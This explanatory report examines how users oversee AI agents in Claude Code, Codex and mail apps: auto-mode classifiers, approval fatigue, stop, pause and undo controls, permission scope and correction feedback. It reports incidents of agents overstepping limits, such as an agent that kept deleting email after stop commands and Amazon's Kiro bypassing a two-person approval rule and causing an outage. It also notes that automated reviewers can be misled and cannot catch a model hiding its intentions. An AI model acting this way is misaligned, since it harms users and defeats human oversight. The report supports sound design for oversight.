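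A request to ask first can be lost during a long task. When a conversation gets too long for the model to process, the software replaces older messages with a summary, which may omit the request. This is called context compaction. Auto mode offers partial protection, because its classifier treats a limit such as "don't push" (don't upload changes to the shared code) as a reason to block matching actions until the user lifts the limit, even if Claude decides that the user's condition has been met. But the classifier rereads the conversation each time, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove the limit. It tells users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

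Claude Code's plan mode shows the same difference within one product. It normally blocks edits until the user approves the plan. In a terminal session where the user has enabled the option to bypass permissions, Claude Code still displays "plan mode" and instructs Claude not to edit during planning, but it doesn't block an attempted edit.

Instructions can be unreliable for other purposes too. In the forum thread *How do you guys work with Codex in auto-approval mode?*, one user reported inconsistent results after instructing Codex to request extra permissions before running commands that needed them. This is a single anecdote about efficiency, not safety, but it involves the same mechanism of relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

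In the OpenClaw incident at Meta, an agent kept deleting a researcher's email after she sent stop commands from her phone. This can happen when a limit is only a message to the agent. If the agent's mail access had allowed archiving but not deletion, it could still have misfiled her email, but it could not have permanently deleted any. Someone would have had to set that limit before the task, and many mail connections may not offer it.

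Gates also depend on good settings and correct software. Codex always asks before an app action marked as destructive, but the app's developer has to mark it. The sandbox also needs occasional repairs. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026) lists a change that made Codex's sandbox fail closed on Linux and Windows, so that forbidden locations stay blocked if something goes wrong. A gate can't stop an unwanted action that its rules permit, so it still matters whether the model keeps to what the user asked for.

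In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write that both agents and the models that check them should have common sense and resist attacks. They also note that OpenAI trains its model to obey policy. This training matters most in Codex's Full Access mode, where the surrounding software enforces no rules.

### From approving each action to automated review

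When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a preview on 24 March 2026, Claude Code asked by default before every file change and shell command. Auto mode became available to all users on 10 July and the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans on 14 August. By late November, it was the default on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The exceptions are organizations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law and unattended runs, both of which start in manual mode. In unattended runs, Claude Code refuses any action that would need approval unless the developer has arranged for that approval.

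OpenAI has moved more slowly. It released Auto-review in April 2026, but in early September it still recommended asking the user for most tasks, and desktop app users had to enable Auto-review in settings before they could select it. It has become easier to switch on from the command line, where an August release let users hand approvals to the reviewer with a single option (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

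OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that frequent approval prompts make people less safe because users look for ways round them. Trębacz and colleagues report that a sizable minority of OpenAI's staff had allowed every command beginning with "python". Since a Python command can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the protection. Anthropic found that in June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed all shell commands, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

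These figures are the best argument for the new default, because they show that many people previously had no check at all. For them, even a classifier that misses some dangerous actions is an improvement.

The companies also want agents to work for longer without stopping. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed most of them, 9,280, without review. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of these and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, leaving three interruptions.

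Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more sets of code changes. Those customers chose to adopt it, so they may have been more productive anyway, and the figure does not measure the quality of the changes. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, adds that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. If Claude misunderstood the request, the user could have nine times as much work to inspect. Auto mode also encourages Claude to continue without asking clarifying questions, unless the user's request calls for them. Users therefore have fewer chances to correct a misunderstood goal, and a classifier that looks for dangerous actions is not meant to correct it for them.

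Less published evidence supports the October change to the Claude apps. Anthropic says it used its earlier findings to strengthen auto mode in all its products, but that the data in its August article apply specifically to Claude Code. Programmers can often reverse an unwanted edit with version control, but people using an app for email or appointments may have no equivalent. Outside tests of Claude Code, such as those by Ji and colleagues, also found that auto mode missed most unauthorized actions when requests left their limits unclear.

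The vendors advise against relying on automated review alone. Snowflake writes that its version "isn't a security boundary". Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer they tested correctly refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, but that testers misled it into approving commands. They also say it can't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

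Some users still want to approve each code change before the agent makes it. In *How to get Codex to ask for approval before making any changes*, a forum user looked for a setting that would require this. Someone suggested planning first, but the user replied that planning was a different feature. Codex's read-only mode comes close, since it requires approval for edits, but the replies show that its name does not make this obvious.

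Even the satisfied customers in Anthropic's article limit what Claude does on its own. An engineer at the software company Gusto leaves auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each action by hand. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use deny rules to block recursive deletes, which remove a folder and everything in it. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, uses auto mode in every session but does not let it approve emails or Slack messages. He does not like Claude to act for him when he is communicating with other people. The Virginia Tech students had much the same objection to the email they never got to read.

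## How can users interrupt, undo and correct an agent, and where should their feedback go?

When an agent works without approval prompts, the user can still watch it, stop it, reverse some of its actions and tell it what to do differently. All of these depend on the user noticing the problem, sometimes within seconds.

### Do experienced users supervise more?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied the company's own product, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026, when the product still asked for approval before each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The study also measured interruptions per turn, which is the agent's work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Users with about 10 sessions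 interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%.

Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch for problems and step in. This is plausible, because someone who approves each action has little reason to interrupt. But the figures don't show whether these users caught the problems. If 100 of 1,000 turns went wrong and users interrupted 90 turns, they could have caught anywhere from none to 90 of the problems. Anthropic also reports the rates of automatic approval and interruption separately, so we don't know whether the same users did both.

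The groups may also contain different kinds of people. The analysis covered users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code briefly and left appear only among the new users. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Users made many interruptions for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user already had enough help to continue alone, and in 5% the user had changed the requirements.

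Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval or confirmation (11%). Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

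*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, reports different results. It collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 4.5%. The two studies covered different users and may have counted questions differently, so it is unclear which is more typical. The developers also pushed back after about 46% of turns, for example by correcting the agent or reporting a failure. Most of their corrections therefore came after the agent had finished, which is often acceptable for code but too late for an email that has already been sent.

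### Finding the mistake in a trace

A user has to find an agent's mistake before correcting it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use traces, each with 12 participants. The studies used Magentic-UI, the Microsoft prototype, and most of the researchers worked at Microsoft.

The first study used the pizza, recipe and aquarium tasks described earlier, probably in the same sessions. Ten of the 12 attempts at the aquarium task ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them worked out the correct answer. In the pizza task, the agent added only two items to the cart, but one participant read in the trace that it had added three and believed this.

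The second study compared three summaries of a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to screenshots, and a specification that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized the error 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each design was used with different tasks, so these differences are only a rough guide. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Plausible plans similarly misled people in the experiment by He and colleagues.

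The third study tested a new interface that made the requirements and assumptions explicit. Participants found errors faster (an effect size of −0.65 standard deviations), but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). The study had only 12 participants, so all three estimates are imprecise. The increase in confidence is worrying because people who feel sure of a wrong answer have little reason to check it again.

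### What stop, pause, takeover and undo must do

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent must not be able to tamper with these controls. It recommends building shutdown and override controls outside the agent's reasoning. A stop button should therefore cut off the agent's access to its tools.

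| Control | What it must do | What happens to an action in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Block all further actions, including those waiting in a queue | Cancel it if that is safe; otherwise finish the step and report it |
| Pause | Block further actions but keep everything needed to continue | Bring it to a safe point and show the user what has changed |
| Takeover | Give the user control of the screen or step and keep the agent from acting there | End it before the user starts, so that they don't both act at once |
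| Undo | Restore the earlier state and list anything it could not restore | Cancel whatever has not taken effect, then reverse the rest |

*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) points out that designers must decide whether an interrupted agent should abort immediately, finish the current step or roll back. The best choice depends on the action. An agent should cancel an email that is still queued. If it is halfway through moving a folder, stopping immediately could leave files in two places, so it is better to finish the move or reverse it. If a shop is already processing a payment, the agent may not know whether it succeeded. The agent should find out before anyone tries again, or the user could pay twice.

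A pause is useful only if the agent can resume its work correctly. *Beyond Training* (2025) describes a system that saves the state of the screen, the partly completed plan and the record of actions. It also pauses when the user clicks on something that conflicts with the agent's next action, so the user doesn't have to find a pause button.

After a takeover, the agent needs to look at the screen again, because the user may have changed the recipient or deleted a draft. The user also needs to know who is in control. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats an intervention as a temporary change to an automated process and says that users should clearly see whether normal operation has resumed. Otherwise, a user might think the agent is still paused when it is already sending mail.

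Redirecting an agent is harder than stopping it, because the agent has to reconcile the new instruction with work it has already done. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents built on six models, using web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew part of a request midway. Even capable agents often continued with outdated assumptions. For example, if the inbox agent has moved the client meeting to Thursday in the calendar and the user then says it should be Friday, the agent must correct the calendar and also use the new day in the email it has yet to write.

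In the first trace study, four participants wanted to return to the step that contained a mistake, change it and continue from there. Four wanted to answer an approval request with an alternative instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

### When the user steps in too late

Several of the failure modes identified by Wang and colleagues concern interventions that came too late or did not work. In 60 of their 695 incidents, someone could see the problem but had no real chance to stop the action before it took effect, and in 54 of these the agent was highly autonomous. In 42 incidents, someone tried to stop the agent or hand the task to a person, but this did not restore human control. Another mode, also with 42 incidents, covers harm that the affected people could not undo or put right. An incident can appear under more than one mode.

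At an Australian telecommunications company, a bot kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the bot could not undo the unnecessary visits.

The number of unwanted actions depends on how fast the agent works and how long the user takes to notice and stop it:

unwanted actions = actions per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to stop)

If an agent permanently deletes five messages a second, and the user takes 20 seconds to notice and another 10 to stop it, the user loses 150 messages. A stop button that worked instantly would save only 50 of them. If the software instead held every deletion for 60 seconds before making it permanent, the user could save all 150. But a 60-second delay would not help a user who is away at lunch.

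### Restoring a file and repairing the effects of a message

To restore a file, the software needs an earlier copy that the agent could not delete. While clearing the cache of a single project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. Without such a copy, attempts to recover the files largely failed. Wang and colleagues conclude that designers cannot add undo afterwards.

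Restoring the old version of a document, even from a good copy, also erases any edits the user has made since the agent changed it. The software should show the differences and let the user reverse only the agent's changes.

A user cannot undo the effects of a message that a client has already read. If the inbox agent gave Tom Baker the wrong day, the user can send a correction, but Baker may already have cancelled another appointment. The correction is also a new action, so the user should be able to read it before it goes out. "Draft a correction" would therefore be a more accurate label than "Undo".

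An agent's actions can affect people who never used it. One agent, while testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed another member from a waiting list. When its user asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the member's place. The Singapore Consensus assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment in which it runs, which may be the company that deploys the agent, the platform provider or both. The people who ran the gym's booking system might have been able to restore the member's place.

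Irreversible actions, such as emailing a customer, may be rare. Claude judged 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls to be irreversible. The calls were made through Anthropic's public API, which lets other companies build on its models. But an agent can make hundreds of calls in one task, and Anthropic could not follow what happened after each call.

### Four destinations for a correction

Suppose the user restores archived contracts and says, "Leave the contracts alone." The instruction could apply to this task or to future ones, and it might also reveal a fault in the product.

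| Destination | What the correction becomes | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Current task | The agent skips contracts for the rest of this clean-up | The agent continues with its old plan |
| Remembered preference | The agent leaves contracts in the inbox whenever it tidies up | The agent applies a one-off request to every later task |
| Permission rule | The software blocks the agent from moving anything labelled "contract" | The rule misses unlabelled contracts or blocks a move the user wants |
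| Product team | A report that the agent archived messages the user still needed | The team treats a personal preference as a general fault |

The agent should apply the user's instruction to the current task first, because it may be about to archive more contracts. The product can then ask whether to remember the instruction. If the user doesn't answer, the instruction should expire with the task, because the user can easily repeat a forgotten preference but may never notice one that the agent has wrongly remembered.

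When an agent remembers a preference, it should also record the circumstances in which it applies. For example, the user may want contracts left in the inbox only while a deal is open. The system in *Beyond Training* analyses the whole sequence of agent actions and user corrections before it uses them as experience for later tasks. This could help it work out why the user intervened, though it might still infer the wrong reason.

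A preference such as "I like short emails" guides the agent's choices and belongs in memory, where a mistake does little harm. An instruction such as "Never email anyone outside the company" needs a permission rule, which limits what the software lets the agent do. The user should be able to see and delete both kinds of instruction in one place.

### How one "yes" becomes too broad

The question "May I send this email to Tom Baker?" covers one message, the only one the user has read. If the user clicks "yes, and don't ask again", the product might allow further messages to Baker about this meeting, all messages to Baker, or all email. Each of these permissions is much broader than the last.

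Claude Code users have given permissions this broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had manually created a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. That includes 5% of active users who had allowed every command and 43% who had allowed something almost as broad. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

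A user who approves a Python script that renames photographs may not realize that a rule allowing all "python" commands would also allow a script that deletes them. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This figure combines the two groups, so we can't tell how many broad permissions began with that click.

Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip its classifier, but those rules apply again when the user changes mode. If a user leaves auto mode to check sensitive work by hand, an old rule might let some commands run without a prompt even though the user expected to see every one.

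Permissions can also outlast their original purpose, as Wang and colleagues found in 44 incidents. In one, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, was assigned to fix a bug and inherited an engineer's elevated access. It bypassed a rule that two people must approve production changes, then deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

A safer product would make "once" or "for this task" the default and give longer permissions an expiry date. It could also show users what a standing rule would allow before they accept it, such as "this lets the agent email any of your 640 contacts". Judging by the numbers from Claude Code, most users will not work out everything a rule allows themselves.

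### Can software predict what a user will permit?

Instead of relying on standing rules, an agent can predict each of the user's answers from earlier ones. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) studied this for data sharing. The researchers recruited 205 people online and asked them to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 permission questions covering areas such as travel, health and finance. They could choose to always share the data, share it but be asked next time, withhold it but be asked next time, or never share it. In five of the questions, the assistant also requested data it did not need.

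The researchers then built a model that combined two methods. A language model used examples of a person's earlier decisions, and collaborative filtering used the decisions of people with similar preferences. The combined model was correct 85.1% of the time, with a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. It was correct 66.9% of the time without any history of the person's decisions, and a history of just one to four requests improved this by 10.8%.

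If these figures all cover the same decisions, and "share" is the answer the model was trying to detect, then out of 1,000 requests people would have wanted to share about 696 items and withhold 304. The model would have wrongly withheld about 103 items and wrongly shared about 46. The wrongly shared items would be more serious, because nobody can take back a passport number once a third party has it, whereas an agent that wrongly withholds something can ask or do without. The model's 85.1% accuracy is also best compared with the roughly 70% that a system would achieve by always sharing.

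Accuracy rose to 94.4% for predictions the model was confident about. The paper's wording is unclear about whether these predictions made up 74.1% of the data or the model declined to predict for 74.1% of it, so the number of prompts that would remain is also unclear.

A model trained on people's choices can also learn their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that the assistant needed some data, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A model that predicted these answers perfectly would share data unnecessarily just as often. People may also agree to share data without giving standing permission. When data was necessary and participants recognized this, they chose "share but ask next time" (47.1%) more often than "always share" (41.8%).

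Participants' choices also depended on the tool. For travel tasks, they chose "always share" for 50.8% of requests involving a weather tool but only 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for "travel" would be too coarse. Participants made these choices in imagined situations, after questions designed to make them think about privacy, so they may behave differently with their own data. For now, such a model seems better suited to suggesting answers or sharing harmless data automatically than to releasing sensitive data without asking.

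### What corrections can tell a product team

A product team can learn from its users' corrections, but each kind of correction has several possible causes.

| Signal | What it may reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Plan edit | The agent misunderstood the request or left out a limit | The user may be adding a preference to a good plan |
| Refusal | The action went beyond the authorized scope | The user may dislike one detail or not understand the request |
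| Interruption | The agent was going wrong or was stuck | The user may have enough help already or want to do the next step |
| Undo | The user did not want the result | The user may have changed their mind |

A refusal is hard to interpret, as is the 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans. A user who refuses an email to Tom Baker may object to the recipient, the wording or the timing, and a team that records only "refused" cannot tell which to fix.

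*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) found that users sometimes stopped a web agent and took over as a precaution, before it had made a mistake, especially when earlier errors had already forced them to repeat the task. They also stepped in to help with drop-down menus and with tests that websites use to block bots. A team that counted every takeover as a mismatch would miss these different reasons.

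A low number of corrections can be just as misleading. Few plan edits or refusals may mean people aren't reading, and few undos may mean they haven't noticed the problem or that undo isn't possible. Baumann and colleagues found that developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in sessions where it wrote nearly all the code they saved, compared with 55.9% where both contributed. But an automated security check found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in the first kind of session and 0.15 in the second. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate of kept code may reflect either better output or less scrutiny.

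Teams can make these signals more useful by asking users for a reason when they correct the agent. After an undo, a mail agent might offer the choices "wrong messages", "right messages, wrong action" and "I changed my mind". It could also record how long the user took to notice the problem, how many actions the agent completed after the stop command, and whether the undo restored everything. If a user gives the same correction in three separate tasks, the agent is probably not remembering it. The team can collect all of this without reading the user's email, and users should be able to choose whether to share any text.

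To find the mismatches that nobody corrected, a team also has to examine tasks in which the user did not intervene. It could ask some users to review a list of the agent's changes a week later and mark any they would not have wanted. If they marked changes in 8 of 100 such tasks, the team would know that its records of edits, refusals, interruptions and undos had missed mismatches in at least those eight tasks.
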